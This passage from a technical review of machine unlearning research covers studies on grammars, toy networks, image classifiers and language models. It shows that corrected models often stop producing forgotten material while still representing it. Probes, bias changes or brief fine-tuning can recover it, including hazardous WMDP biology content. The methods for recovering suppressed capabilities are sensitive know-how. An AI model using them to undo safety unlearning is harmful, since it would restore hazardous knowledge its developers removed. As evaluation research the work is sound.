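Luo and colleagues repeated the experiment at learning rates (η) of 0.00003, 0.0001 and 0.0003. The time until the output changed was proportional to 1/η, while the time until the representations decayed was proportional to 1/η². The inverse-square relationship held for both q^R and the linear probes.

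The explanation lies in how the weights move. The researchers used Adam, a common training algorithm that rescales its updates so that each step moves a weight by roughly η, whatever the size of the gradient. If the gradient keeps pointing the same way, a weight moves about ηt in t steps. If the direction fluctuates at random, most steps cancel and the typical distance is only η√t. Moving a distance D therefore takes about D/η steps in the first case and (D/η)² in the second. Fine-tuning pushes the output steadily away from the deleted rules. On this account, the rules' representations receive no steady push and degrade only because random differences between training batches move the weights in varying directions.

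Suppose at some learning rate the output changes after 1,000 steps and the representations decay after 1,000,000. At half that rate, the output takes 2,000 steps and the representations 4,000,000. A developer who halves the learning rate and trains twice as long will get the same output as before, but the representations will be only half as far toward decay. Developers choose lower learning rates to protect a model's other abilities, but these rates also slow the decay of the representations they are trying to remove.

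Luo and colleagues tested the explanation by changing the loss to ignore any wrong token whose logit was already 8 points below the highest. This ended the steady push against the deleted rules once the output had changed, but q^R fell along the same curve as before. The decay therefore doesn't come from increasingly strong suppression of the output. The researchers derived the timing of the fast process from a simplified model with fixed representations. That model matched the real network only for the bottom level, and they say it is still an open problem why the formula works for the higher levels.

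Two common training settings changed the slow process without affecting the fast one. The first, weight decay, shrinks every weight by a fraction ηλ at each step, where λ sets its strength. This changes the weights substantially over about 1/(ηλ) steps, or 100,000 steps if η is 0.0001 and λ is 0.1. The representations disappeared sooner when this period was shorter than the time they would otherwise have lasted. The second setting pulls the weights back toward their pretrained values. A weak pull delayed the loss of the representations, and a strong enough one kept the probes' accuracy near 100% for the whole run, although the network still stopped writing with the deleted rules on the same schedule. One regularization setting can therefore cause large internal differences between two networks with practically the same output.

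The grammar experiment also shows how other tests for latent capabilities can fail. When the researchers started a sequence with deleted rules and let the network continue it, the network hardly ever used deleted rules. But its continuation usually fit the symbol that the opening stood for, so the network had interpreted the deleted rules correctly. Someone who tried to bring back the old behavior by prompting would have wrongly concluded that the network had lost the rules.

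The relearning test can also mislead, because slow relearning does not prove that a rule was erased. Luo and colleagues retrained one network on the full grammar from various points in its fine-tuning. When they started after suppression but before the representations decayed, the network relearned the rules at the upper three levels faster than an untrained network learns them. It always relearned the bottom-level rules more slowly than an untrained network, even when probes could still decode the symbols almost perfectly. An untrained network learns these simple rules in very few steps, while the fine-tuned one must first undo their suppression.

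### Forgetting a language

To see whether the pattern extends to real text, Luo and colleagues trained a model with 34 million parameters on documents whose sentences switched at random between English and French, then fine-tuned it on English alone. The model stopped writing French well before step 100. They also compared its hidden states for French sentences with its hidden states for the same sentences with the words shuffled. The two sets of states became much more alike only after step 100, which suggests that the model was losing the ability to tell coherent French from scrambled French.

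The relearning test gave the same result. When retrained on both languages from step 100, the model recovered its French almost immediately. Recovery from step 1,000 or later took much longer, nearly as long as for a model that had learned only English. That English-only model is the reference model here, so the French was close to erased by this report's standard. The researchers found a similar pattern for English and Turkish.

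This happened much sooner than the results from the grammar might suggest, since 1,000 steps of fine-tuning is only 1% of the 100,000 steps of pretraining. Random drift may not be the whole cause. The researchers fine-tuned the bilingual models at a single learning rate, so they have not shown that the inverse-square rule holds for natural language. They also fine-tuned two versions of Qwen2.5-Coder, an open model for writing code, to use only one style of indentation or string formatting, but found a similar separation only "in limited cases".

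### A feature behind a threshold

In the grammar experiment, the deleted rules never appeared in the fine-tuning data. *Hidden, Not Deleted* (Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri, 2026) studies a case where the unwanted feature keeps appearing in the input and the network only has to stop reproducing it in the output. The network has 144 parameters. It receives 16 features, each present 10% of the time, compresses them into a hidden state of four numbers, and is trained to reconstruct all 16. The features overlap because they share so few numbers. In the main experiment, the researchers gave two features, A and B, exactly opposite directions in the hidden state, then trained the network to keep its output for B near zero.

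A and B share an axis in this network's hidden state, so erasing B with LEACE more than doubled the error in reconstructing A. Suppressing only B's output left A's error unchanged. The researchers held the encoder fixed at this stage, so training could not alter the hidden state.

The network computes a score for B and passes it through a ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. Suppose the score is +0.5 when B is present and −0.5 when A is. If training lowers the bias (a constant added to the score) by 1, the scores become −0.5 and −1.5, and both outputs are zero. The network still distinguishes A from B, but the ReLU removes the difference from the output. Raising the bias by 1 restores it.

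In 100 such networks, the output's AUROC for detecting B averaged 0.505 after suppression. When Samanta and colleagues restored only the one saved bias, the average rose to 0.815. The repaired networks detected 35.5% of the cases where B was present, with about 1% false alarms. Perfect recovery was impossible because A at strength 0.3 has the same effect on the hidden state as A at 0.6 together with B at 0.3.

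They also tried replacing the ReLU with the absolute value of the score. In the example above, this would give outputs of 0.5 for B and 1.5 for A, which is the wrong order. The real networks made the same mistake, with an AUROC of 0.159, far worse than guessing. Because the output for B did grow, a test that only checks whether a suppressed output has grown would have counted this as a success.

The researchers then looked for cases where restoring the bias fails. In networks with an extra trainable layer, it raised the AUROC only to 0.538, compared with 0.787 before suppression. With GELU, a smooth alternative to ReLU, the typical size of the output had fallen from 0.136 to 0.007, but its AUROC was still 0.851, almost the same as before suppression, so there was nothing to recover. When the researchers let the encoder train at the same rate as the rest of the network, B's contribution to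 the hidden state shrank from 0.2 to 0.0023, and restoring the bias had no effect.

Much of this shrinkage had little to do with suppressing B. When the researchers removed B's output from the loss and trained only the other 15 outputs, B's contribution again fell to 0.0025, and a linear probe's AUROC dropped from 0.867 to 0.508. In a control where they set B to zero in every input, its contribution stayed at 0.2, because a feature that is always absent produces no gradient for its own weights.

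B shrank because it interfered with the other features. Let v be B's contribution to the hidden state, σ² the variance of B, n the number of outputs and H a matrix that describes how strongly the other outputs respond to each direction. If B is independent of the other features and the rest of the network stays fixed, B increases the error on the other outputs by (σ²/n)vᵀHv. Training can lower that error by shrinking every part of v that affects the other outputs. If B helped predict another feature, training might preserve it.

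Even then, a very faint trace of B could be decoded. The linear probe was near chance, but a nonlinear probe made of many small decision trees reached an AUROC of 0.718, down from 0.931 before suppression. When the researchers added noise 10% as large as the original hidden state, this probe also fell to near chance, at 0.506.

Samanta and colleagues warn against applying these results to language models. They tried the bias change in a small transformer, where it raised the probability of the suppressed token from 0.00306 to 0.00347. But raising a token's bias always raises its probability, so the increase does not show whether the transformer still had information about when to use the token.

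### Reading knowledge from the weights

In these studies, researchers had to infer from hidden states or behavior what a network still contained. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (Kodama, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) used two-layer networks simple enough to inspect directly. The researchers trained each network to recognize whether an input satisfies at least one of several clauses, where a clause might require variables 6, 10, 11 and 15 all to be true. After training, some first-layer neurons have clearly positive weights on exactly the variables of a clause, so the clause is visible in a picture of the weights.

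They removed one or two clauses with three methods, tuned so that the network missed the target clause completely but still recognized the others. Gradient ascent trains against the clause. The task-vector method trains a copy to recognize the clause better, then subtracts the resulting change from the original weights. Distillation trains a new network from random weights to imitate the original on data without the clause. The researchers compared the weights before and after by cosine distance, where 0 means the same direction and 1 means unrelated. They then fine-tuned each network for up to 60 steps and recorded when it again recognized 80% of the target cases. These are the results for clauses with no variables in common:

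| Method | Distance from the original weights | Steps, target clause only | Steps, all clauses | Steps, other clauses only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.000–0.002 | 7 | 9 | 37 (54% never recovered) |
| Task vector | 0.004–0.017 | 10 | 10 | 14 (17% never recovered) |
| Distillation | 0.989–1.013 | 17 | never | never |

Gradient ascent and task vectors left the clause almost unchanged in the weights, although the networks completely stopped recognizing it. Recognition often returned even when the fine-tuning data contained only other clauses. To see why, Kodama and colleagues measured how much of the weights' movement during this fine-tuning was along the line on which erasure had moved them. When the clause had been erased with task vectors, the share averaged between 0.96 and 1. Random movement would give about 0.3 to 0.4 for clauses of this size, so chance alone does not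 explain the recovery. The measure does not distinguish movement back along the line from movement further out, but the return of recognition suggests that the weights were moving back.

The recovery times need some caution because the criterion counts only correct detections. A network that had only become more likely to answer "true" would also pass, much as with the absolute-value trick. This is especially likely to matter when all the fine-tuning examples satisfy the target clause, and it may be why even the distilled networks, which had never encoded the clause, passed after 17 steps. A bias toward "true" explains less when the examples came from the other clauses, because the distilled networks then did not pass, while most of the networks erased with task vectors did.

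### What carries over to large models

The small models prove that a network can stop producing something it still represents almost perfectly. It can also fail to respond to prompts, relearn slowly, or show nothing on a linear probe while still holding some of the information. So none of these results is enough by itself to show that a model of any size has lost the information. Researchers can't assume that these tests work better on a large model, where they know less about what the network contained.

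The location of the change seems to carry over too. *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) reports that small models trained to refuse a copying task implement the refusal mainly in their last two layers. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) reports that in language models fine-tuned on several languages, unlearning barely changes the hidden states in the first two-thirds of the layers. Both results fit the idea of a wrapper, which *Behemoth* (2026) notes was established mostly in a synthetic setting.

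The speeds probably do not carry over to large models. Luo and colleagues suggest that large models whose suppressed abilities can be recovered are in the interval between the two timescales. This is plausible for short corrections at low learning rates, but Luo and colleagues assume for the slow process that the unwanted material is absent from the training data. Gradient ascent and NPO train directly on the forget set, so they can keep changing the early layers as well as the late ones, and RMU is designed to do this at a chosen layer.

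There is also no general rule for what further training on other material does. It let the deleted grammar rules drift, wore away feature B, and brought back the logical clauses. The outcome seems to depend on whether the unwanted feature still appears in the data and whether it helps or hinders the other tasks. Most facts in a large language model are related to many others, unlike the autoencoder's features, which are independent.

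Knowledge of invented things may also be easier to remove than knowledge of real ones. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026) tested models that process images and text on real faces and landmarks learned in pretraining and on fictitious ones added by fine-tuning. During unlearning, performance on the fictitious ones collapsed much faster. This concern applies to experiments with TOFU's invented authors as well as to those with the small models.

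Large models also differ in their general knowledge, which makes relearning harder to interpret. An untrained network is a reasonable baseline for relearning an artificial grammar, because nothing else the network learned could help with it. But *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) found that general pretraining alone can be enough for BERT-Tiny, a small two-layer language model, to learn the target material quickly. The relearning test therefore needs a reference model with the same general pretraining.

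## Comparisons with models that never learned the material

Hardly anyone can afford to retrain a large language model without some of its training data for comparison, but image classifiers are far cheaper to retrain. *Erased, but Not Gone* reports training ten reference models in about an hour on a single A100, a processor common in AI work. It is therefore practical to run the same probe on an image classifier that never saw the forgotten material, and the probe often succeeds there too.

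These studies usually remove a whole class of pictures, such as airplanes. They mostly use CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, collections of small photographs with 10, 100 and 200 classes.

### Forgotten by the output, recovered by a probe

In *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026) trained ResNets, a standard type of image network, on each collection and applied seven unlearning methods. Random-label unlearning continues training the network on the forget set with random wrong labels. NegGrad+ works like GradDiff in language models. SCRUB trains the network to match the original model on the retain set and differ from it on the forget set.

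The researchers then trained a linear probe on each corrected model's last hidden state, using correctly labeled training images from every class, including the forgotten one. They scored each probe on test images of the forgotten class.

Random-label unlearning of one CIFAR-10 class reduced the model's own accuracy on that class from 93.98% to zero, and its accuracy on the other nine by only about a point. The probe still identified 92.49% of the forgotten class. In a run that removed airplanes, the model's accuracy on them reached zero within the first few steps, but the probe's accuracy hardly changed throughout.

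Gao and colleagues also tried a simpler rule, which assigns each image to the class with the nearest average hidden state. The rule correctly classified 80.25% of the images from the forgotten class, so these images still formed a cluster of their own.

### Why changing the last layer is enough

The researchers explain the mismatch with neural collapse, a pattern that appears late in the training of many classifiers. Each class's hidden states cluster around their average, the class averages spread out evenly, and each class's row in the output matrix W aligns with that class's average.

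Suppose a collapsed network has three classes and a hidden state of two numbers. The class averages are (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), and the rows of W are the same three vectors. An image of class 1 gets the scores 1, −0.5 and −0.5, so the network classifies it correctly. If the first row is reversed to (−1, 0), the same image scores −1, −0.5 and −0.5, and the network never outputs class 1. An image of class 2 now scores 0.5, 1 and −0.5, which is still correct. Images of class 3 are also still classified correctly, and every hidden state is unchanged.

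Gao and colleagues prove that gradient ascent on one class, combined with ordinary training on the rest, leads to much the same solution. If μ_k is the average of the forgotten class, that class's row becomes −(1 − γ)μ_k, and the row of every other class i becomes proportional to αμ_i + βμ_k, where α, β and γ are between 0 and 1. The other rows now contain some of the forgotten class's direction, so the network assigns that class's images to the other classes. The trained networks also showed this pattern after unlearning, with the retained classes' rows staying close to their class averages and the forgotten class's row moving away from its own.

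The proof shows that a model can produce the unlearned outputs without any change to its hidden states. Because it assumes that those states stay fixed, it can't show that unlearning leaves them alone. In a supporting experiment, the researchers applied random-label unlearning to the last layer only, which left the hidden states exactly as they were in the original model. Accuracy on the forgotten CIFAR-10 class was again zero, and accuracy on the others was 93.39%, slightly better than after updating the whole network.

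### What the reference model scores

Gao and colleagues also ran the probe on reference models they had trained without the forgotten classes. This comparison tests the seemingly strong evidence so far that random-label unlearning only suppresses a class. The table shows the probe's accuracy on those classes in percent, with the difference from the reference in parentheses.

| Classes removed | Original | Reference | Random-label | NegGrad+ |
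|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 1 class | 94.02 | 77.35 | 92.49 (+15.14) | 67.09 (−10.26) |
| CIFAR-10, 3 classes | 94.00 | 67.33 | 90.25 (+22.92) | 73.91 (+6.58) |
| CIFAR-100, 1 class | 75.00 | 85.20 | 79.00 (−6.20) | 67.20 (−18.00) |
| CIFAR-100, 10 classes | 75.90 | 60.94 | 72.08 (+11.14) | 62.32 (+1.38) |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 1 class | 60.80 | 46.40 | 58.00 (+11.60) | 58.00 (+11.60) |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 20 classes | 66.08 | 30.36 | 57.82 (+27.46) | 54.68 (+24.32) |

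When a reference model is trained without one of the CIFAR-10 classes, a probe can still identify 77.35% of that class's images. The model learned to recognize shapes, textures and backgrounds to tell the other nine classes apart, and these features also help to separate the tenth. These features come from training. Cai, Kim and Joo (2026), in *Forgotten but Recognizable*, report that a linear probe on CIFAR-100 identified 75.50% of the forgotten images in a reference model but only 4.61% in a network with random weights. Across 36 combinations of dataset, network and number of forgotten classes, they also found that probes generally recovered more from reference models when the original model was more accurate.

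Most of the 92.49% probe accuracy after random-label unlearning can therefore be reached without any surviving knowledge of the class, so the evidence for retention is the remaining 15.14 points. That difference is fairly reliable because Gao and colleagues averaged it over all ten CIFAR-10 classes, each with 1,000 test images. The evidence is even stronger for the 20 Tiny-ImageNet classes, where five methods each cut the model's own accuracy on the forgotten classes below 10% but left probe accuracy 24 to 31 points above the reference.

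A raw probe score can be misleading. After NegGrad+ was used to remove one CIFAR-10 class, the probe scored 67.09%, far above the 10% expected from guessing but 10.26 points below its score on a network that never saw the class. Generally useful features could therefore account for the whole score. Some knowledge of the class may still survive, because damage to general features could lower the score by more than the surviving knowledge raises it. On the 20 Tiny-ImageNet classes, NegGrad+ left the probe 24.32 points above the reference, so the CIFAR-10 result doesn't show that the method always erases knowledge.

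The oddest result is for one CIFAR-100 class, on which the reference model scored 10.20 points higher than the original. The reference model never saw this class, so the higher score can't mean that it knows the class better. Part of the explanation may be that the score counts correctly identified images of the class but doesn't penalize assigning other images to it. On the other 99 classes, the probe on the reference model was right 74.09% of the time, compared with 76.01% for the model's own classifier, a difference of about 190 errors. The removed class has only 100 test images. If the probe wrongly assigned many of those 190 images to the removed class, it scored well partly by guessing that class too often.

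Chance may also explain some of the differences. The single-class results for CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet are averages over just five classes, with 100 test images per class for CIFAR-100 and 50 for Tiny-ImageNet. For Tiny-ImageNet, the reference scores varied between classes with a standard deviation of 16.88 points, so the standard error of their average is about 7.5 points. The differences of 11.60 points in that row are therefore weak evidence of retention.

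Removing more classes at once also lowers the reference score. One CIFAR-100 run removed bears, lions, tigers and seven other large mammals, which left the reference model few similar animals to learn from. Retention is easier to detect in such cases because the gap between the reference and original models' scores is larger. When only one class is removed and its close relatives remain, a probe will probably succeed whatever the correction did.

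### Should a probe fail completely?

Gao and colleagues attribute the reference model's high probe scores to features that carry over between classes, but they still treat a lower score as better, even when it is below the reference model's. Their proposed method, which ties each output row to its class average, often produces scores below the reference.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues argue that "zero is the wrong target" for a corrected model's probe score. They instead measure, layer by layer, how far the score is from the average for several reference models that never learned the material. A score above the reference range suggests that the method hid the data. A score below it suggests that the method erased more than retraining would, which an observer can also detect. They used 14 methods to make a small network forget the handwritten digit 3 and compared the results with five reference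 models. Almost every method reduced accuracy on the digit to 0.6% or less. However, gradient-based methods left the digit easier to relearn than in the reference models, while methods that delete directions from the hidden state produced scores below the reference range. None of the approximate methods matched the reference models on every probe.

The disagreement is about the purpose of a correction. Cai and colleagues give the example of a company that releases the hidden states of a face-recognition model. If someone asks to be removed, retraining without their photographs does not protect them, because anyone with a few pictures of them can train a probe on the new hidden states. If the purpose is to protect that person, the probe should fail. But a probe's success on a reference model shows a capability that the model would have had without the forget set, so it doesn't show whether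 a correction removed what the model had learned from that set. Testing that requires the difference between the probe's results on the corrected model and on the reference model.

Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision Models Truly Forget?*, call this difference the forgetting gap. They studied networks split between organizations that have to send each other hidden states, and found gaps of up to 15.4 points in models that passed tests of their output. However, some of their high probe scores do not indicate hidden knowledge. After one model was fine-tuned on the retain set of a chest X-ray collection, a probe could pick out the class it was meant to forget with 96.2% accuracy, but the model itself still classified 91.8% of that class correctly, so nothing had been suppressed.

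They also removed a random 5% or 10% of the images instead of whole classes. A probe used to distinguish the removed images from the retained ones was then right about half the time, no better than guessing. Images of one class look alike, but randomly chosen images have nothing in common except their place in the training data. A probe that detects a shared property is therefore unsuitable for checking whether a model has forgotten individual records.

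### Comparing whole patterns of hidden states

A probe tests for one property at a time. To compare hidden states more broadly, *Erased, but Not Gone* uses linear CKA. Let X be a matrix with one row per image, containing its hidden state in one model, and let Y be the same for another model. The matrices K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ then contain the similarity of every pair of images within each model. In the version that *RL's Razor* (2025) writes out, centering replaces K with K̄ = HKH and L with L̄ = HLH, where H = I − (1/n)11ᵀ and n is the number of images. This has the same effect as subtracting the average hidden state from every row. The score is

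CKA = ⟨K̄, L̄⟩ / (‖K̄‖ ‖L̄‖)

where ⟨K̄, L̄⟩ multiplies the corresponding entries and adds them up, and ‖K̄‖ is the square root of ⟨K̄, K̄⟩.

Three models process four pictures, which show an airplane and a ship, each against a blue and a gray sky. Model A's hidden state is a single number, 1 for airplanes and −1 for ships. Model B uses −2 for airplanes and 2 for ships. The CKA between A and B is 1 because they group the pictures in the same way. Model C stores the same number as A and a second number that is s for a blue sky and −s for a gray one. A and C separate airplanes from ships equally well, but their CKA is 1/√(1 + s⁴), which is 0.71 if s is 1 and 0.11 if s is 3.

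In general, a low CKA score does not reveal how two representations differ. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) shows that irrelevant noise can lower the CKA between otherwise identical representations, and *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that CKA can approach zero for models that compute the same function.

In *Erased, but Not Gone*, researchers removed one class from a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10. They computed CKA on the forget set between each model and the ten reference models, then averaged the scores. An eleventh reference model served as a control. They also trained linear probes and ran a relearning test with five images of the forgotten class, counting the passes over the data (epochs) until a model recognized at least 90% of that class. SSD, which weakens the weights most important to the forget set, and Amnesiac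 are both established unlearning methods.

| Model | Own accuracy on forgotten class (%) | CKA with references | Probe accuracy (%) | Relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.00 | 0.800 | 45.14 | 44–48 epochs (7 of 10 models) |
| Original | 98.65 | 0.580 | 98.20 | not applicable |
| SCRUB | 0.00 | 0.517 | 46.02 | 4–5 epochs (3 of 3 runs) |
| SSD | 0.00 | 0.603 | 70.24 | 25–35 epochs (3 of 3 runs) |
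| Amnesiac | 0.00 | 0.087 | 74.68 | never (0 of 3 runs) |

Two reference models don't match perfectly because training involves chance, so the target CKA is 0.800. SCRUB's model scored 0.517, lower than the original model, which had forgotten nothing. A low CKA therefore doesn't mean that knowledge survived. SCRUB's probe score was within a point of the reference. The correction evidently changed the hidden states a great deal, but not in the way that retraining does.

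SCRUB's fast relearning does not contradict this. By the time its model recognized the forgotten class again, its accuracy on all the other classes was zero, so it was probably assigning every image to that class. The Amnesiac model is harder to interpret. Its CKA of 0.087 indicates almost no similarity to the references, and a probe recovered far more of the class from it than from a reference, yet it never relearned the class from the five images. SSD gives the clearest evidence of retention. Its probe score was 25 points above the reference, and it relearned the class sooner than any reference model while staying more accurate on the other classes.

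Raw probe scores also vary between laboratories. Gao and colleagues got 77.35% from their CIFAR-10 reference models, while *Erased, but Not Gone* reports 45.14%, although both used the same kind of network and removed one class. They trained the networks and probes differently, and Gao and colleagues averaged over all ten classes. After SCRUB, the scores were 74.79% and 46.02%, which differ from their own references by only −2.56 and +0.88 points. A raw accuracy threshold set between these two scores would have led to opposite conclusions about the same method.

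### Deciding whether a difference is more than chance

*Erased, but Not Gone* also compares the direction in which a correction moves the hidden states. For a set of images, the researchers measured how the average hidden state shifted from the original model to the corrected model and from the original model to each reference model, then computed the cosine between the two shifts. A cosine of 1 means the same direction, and −1 the opposite. SCRUB's cosine was 0.925 on the forget set but −0.280 on the retain set, where a held-out reference model's was 0.543. In a supplementary comparison, SCRUB moved the average hidden state of the retained classes about 4.6 times as far as retraining did.

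The high values on the forget set are weaker evidence than they appear because both shifts start from the original model's average, so models that move well away from it will agree to some extent anyway. Directions are also comparable only if the networks store information in the same coordinates. The researchers started their CIFAR-10 networks from weights pretrained on CIFAR-100, which probably helped align the coordinates but means the reference models were not trained entirely from scratch.

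For all these measures, they resampled the ten reference models 10,000 times to estimate how much reference models differ from one another. For CKA on the forget set, the range was about 0.777 to 0.836. They classified a corrected model as detected if it fell outside the range in at least 95% of the resamples, as having no signature if it did so in 5% or less, and as inconclusive otherwise. The rule flagged all seven tested methods on every forget-set measure and never flagged the held-out reference model.

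The researchers stress that the test is one-sided. A model outside the range is inconsistent with retraining, but a model inside it may still retain something the measure misses. The test also doesn't distinguish retention from damage. UNSIR, a method that left its model with only 27.55% accuracy on the retained classes, got the same result as SSD.

They also prove that a model can match a reference model's outputs exactly and still differ from it internally. Their proof adds a fixed vector z₀, with Wz₀ = 0, to the reference model's hidden state for every image in the forget set. A language model's last layer may have no such vector, but a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 has at least 502 linearly independent ones, because its last layer reduces 512 numbers to ten scores.

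### When there is no reference model

For most large language models, nobody has trained a version without the material in question. *Position* (2026), a paper on the overuse of the term "machine unlearning", recommends that researchers in that case choose the strongest reasonable substitute and state what it is. It adds that unlearning should not suppress a capability that the reference model also has.

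The most common substitute is to repeat only the last stage of training. *Erased, but Not Gone* suggests this for cases where the forget set was part of a later fine-tuning, and TOFU's reference models are made this way. But the reference model keeps anything it learned about the material in pretraining. For example, Gao and colleagues took a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, and fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10 with one class included (the original model) or left out (the reference). The probe identified 98.17% of that class in the original model and 97.71% in the reference. That leaves only 0.46 points in which to detect retention, compared with 16.67 points for the ResNets trained from scratch.

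The problem is worst if developers freeze the pretrained network and train only a new last layer, because the reference and the original then have identical hidden states. When Cai and colleagues tested a face-recognition model trained this way, their probe recognized a removed person 98.89% of the time in both the reference and the original. TOFU avoids this problem by using invented authors. A reference model for WMDP's biosecurity questions would have to be pretrained on data that left out the relevant biology.

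A network with random weights needs no training, but it is much too weak a baseline. Cai and colleagues' CIFAR-100 reference model scored 75.50%, against 4.61% for the random network, so by that standard the reference model would seem to retain a class it was never trained on.

Other researchers vary the test material instead of the model. *The Erasure Illusion* (2025) generates text that is related to the forget set but does not overlap with it, then tests models on both after unlearning with NPO or RMU. This can show that a correction works only on the exact forget set, but not how a model that was never trained on the forget set would have scored.

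CKA has a poor record as a test of what language models know, and it also has practical problems here. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) explains that the standard score drifts toward 1, even for unrelated data, when there are few samples and many features. TOFU is such a case, with at most 400 forget-set questions and 4,096 numbers per hidden state. A corrected version exists for such cases, but it still needs a second model to compare with.

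Relearning tests also need a reference model, because a model can learn the answers from the test itself. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) found in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* that some tests give the model so much new information that it may relearn the answers from them. They recommend that tests add as little information as possible.

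## Probes on language models after unlearning

Two early studies that probed language models after unlearning, both from 2024, got opposite results. Li and colleagues, who introduced RMU together with the WMDP questions, trained a linear probe at each layer to pick the right answers to multiple-choice questions. After RMU, the probes recovered little knowledge of the answers. Lynch, Guo and colleagues, in *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*, tested a model trained to forget Harry Potter. They concluded that it represented the supposedly forgotten knowledge about as well as the original model did.

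The corrections were different, so both results could be right. But choosing among a few given answers is a narrow test, and a model might fail it even though its hidden states still contain enough information to write the answer out. Reisizadeh and colleagues built their generative probes to check for this.

### A probe that writes out the answer

Each layer of each corrected model had its own probe, trained from a copy of the model's output matrix W. To answer a question from layer 28, the frozen model processes the question only up to that layer, and the probe turns the hidden state at the last position into a score for every token. The chosen token is added to the text, and the process repeats until the answer is complete.

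The researchers used 80% of each forget set's questions to train the probe and kept 20% for testing. Training raised the probability of each token of the correct answer, given the question and the answer so far. It ran for at most 50 passes over the data and stopped early if three passes brought no improvement.

| Benchmark | Model | Corrections | How they scored the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU, 400 questions about 20 authors | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | NPO, SimNPO, RMU | Another model checks whether the reply implies the right answer |
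| MUSE news, 100 articles and 100 questions | Llama-2-7B | GradDiff, NPO, SimNPO, SURE, SAM | Word overlap with the true text |
| WMDP biology, rewritten as open questions | Zephyr-7B | GradDiff, NPO, SimNPO, RMU | A language model grades the reply from 1 to 4 |

SAM is a version of NPO designed to resist relearning, and SURE is meant to survive rounding a model's weights to fewer bits.

On TOFU, the probes recovered more than the output revealed for almost every unlearning method. On the MUSE questions, probes on the final layers did better than the output for all five methods, and on the MUSE articles, probes recovered text from several layers. On WMDP, models corrected with GradDiff, NPO or SimNPO wrote answers that received close to the lowest possible grade, but the probes still extracted substantial hazardous content.

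The layer-28 probe correctly answered the question about Elton John's stag party after SAM, as it had after NPO and SimNPO. The model itself answered 2001, while the probe gave 2005. But the probe's answer may not come from the news article that the model was supposed to forget. John and Furnish entered into a civil partnership in December 2005, and newspapers had covered it for years before Meta trained Llama 2, so a model not trained on the article might well place the stag party in the same year.

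### How much the probe learned by itself

The probe for Llama-2-7B has 131 million weights (32,000 by 4,096). The probe for the smaller Llama model has about 263 million, because that model's vocabulary is four times as large, and on TOFU it was trained on only 320 questions. A probe that large can memorize so few questions, so only the results on held-out questions count.

Testing a probe on held-out questions rules out the simplest kind of memorization, because the probe has never seen those questions with their answers. This works fairly well on WMDP, where most questions are about separate facts, but less well on TOFU, where each author has 20 questions with overlapping answers. Reisizadeh and colleagues do not say whether they kept each author's questions together when they split the data. If they split the questions at random, a typical held-out question has about 15 others about the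 same author in the training set.

Suppose several of the probe's training answers mention that Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, one of the invented authors, writes French literature. The probe can learn to raise the score of "French" whenever the hidden state contains his name. It will then correctly answer a held-out question about his genre, even on a model that was never trained on text about him.

Testing the same probe on a reference model would show how often this happens, but the researchers compared the corrected models only with the original, which had learned the forget set. Without a reference model, it is unclear how much of a probe's score comes from knowledge that survived the correction. For TOFU, this control would have required only one more short fine-tuning run on a small model.

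The corrected models' own output also needs a closer look. These are the scores before any probing, out of 100:

| Model | TOFU, one reply | TOFU, best of 64 replies | MUSE articles | MUSE questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 26.7 | 84.3 | 56.3 | 63.7 |
| GradDiff | 22.4 | 80.5 | 22.5 | 53.4 |
| NPO | 18.6 | 75.9 | 0.3 | 41.3 |
| SimNPO | 15.6 | 76.4 | 13.9 | 47.1 |
| RMU | 17.4 | 96.7 | not tested | not tested |
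| SURE | not tested | not tested | 0.0 | 38.7 |
| SAM | not tested | not tested | 0.0 | 42.3 |

The paper reports almost no verbatim leakage from the articles in the output, but this is true only of NPO, SURE and SAM. On the MUSE questions, every corrected model kept at least 60% of the original model's score. The corrected models still output many of the facts, so it isn't surprising that a probe finds facts in their hidden states.

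The scores of 0.0 for the articles are suspiciously low, even though they look like the cleanest cases of suppression. Any two English news stories share words such as "the" and "said", so a model that continued the article with ordinary prose would score above zero. The zeros suggest that the model had stopped writing ordinary prose on these prompts. A probe trained on 80 news articles could then raise the score by making the output fluent news text again, without recovering any particular article.

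The test sets are also small. The MUSE test set is a fifth of 100 questions, so each of its 20 questions is worth five points. On TOFU's 80 held-out questions, a score of 20% has a standard error of about 4.5 points, or more if answers about the same author tend to be right or wrong together. For the MUSE questions, the researchers measured only how many of the correct keywords appeared in the reply. A probe that gave the right year followed by nonsense, as it did for SAM in the stag-party example, received a perfect score.

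They also ran relearning tests, which have the same weakness. After 75 steps of fine-tuning on a small part of the forget set, the SimNPO model's score on the MUSE articles rose from 13.9 to 78.9. The original model had scored 56.3, so the fine-tuning must have taught the model something new as well as recovering what it had kept.

### Why linear probes missed what the generative probe found

RMU did well on the linear probes in the WMDP paper, and it lowers multiple-choice accuracy more than SimNPO or NPO. Reisizadeh and colleagues cite accuracies of 31.2% for RMU, 41.6% for SimNPO and 42.5% for NPO, where guessing would give 25%. With generative probes the order reversed, and RMU leaked considerably more information than the other two.

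The generative probe, like the multiple-choice probe, is linear at each token, where it multiplies the hidden state by a matrix. Linearity therefore cannot explain the difference in their results. The generative probe has the advantage of starting from a matrix that already turns hidden states into words. The model's frozen layers also process the text again after every token, so the first words of an answer can help to recover the rest. The multiple-choice probe has to find the right option in a single hidden state.

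This makes it plausible that RMU scrambles the hidden state at the point where the model would choose an option and leaves much of its knowledge of biology intact. But the two tests also differed in training data and scoring, and neither included a model that had learned ordinary biology without the hazardous material. Such a model might produce some of the same answers.

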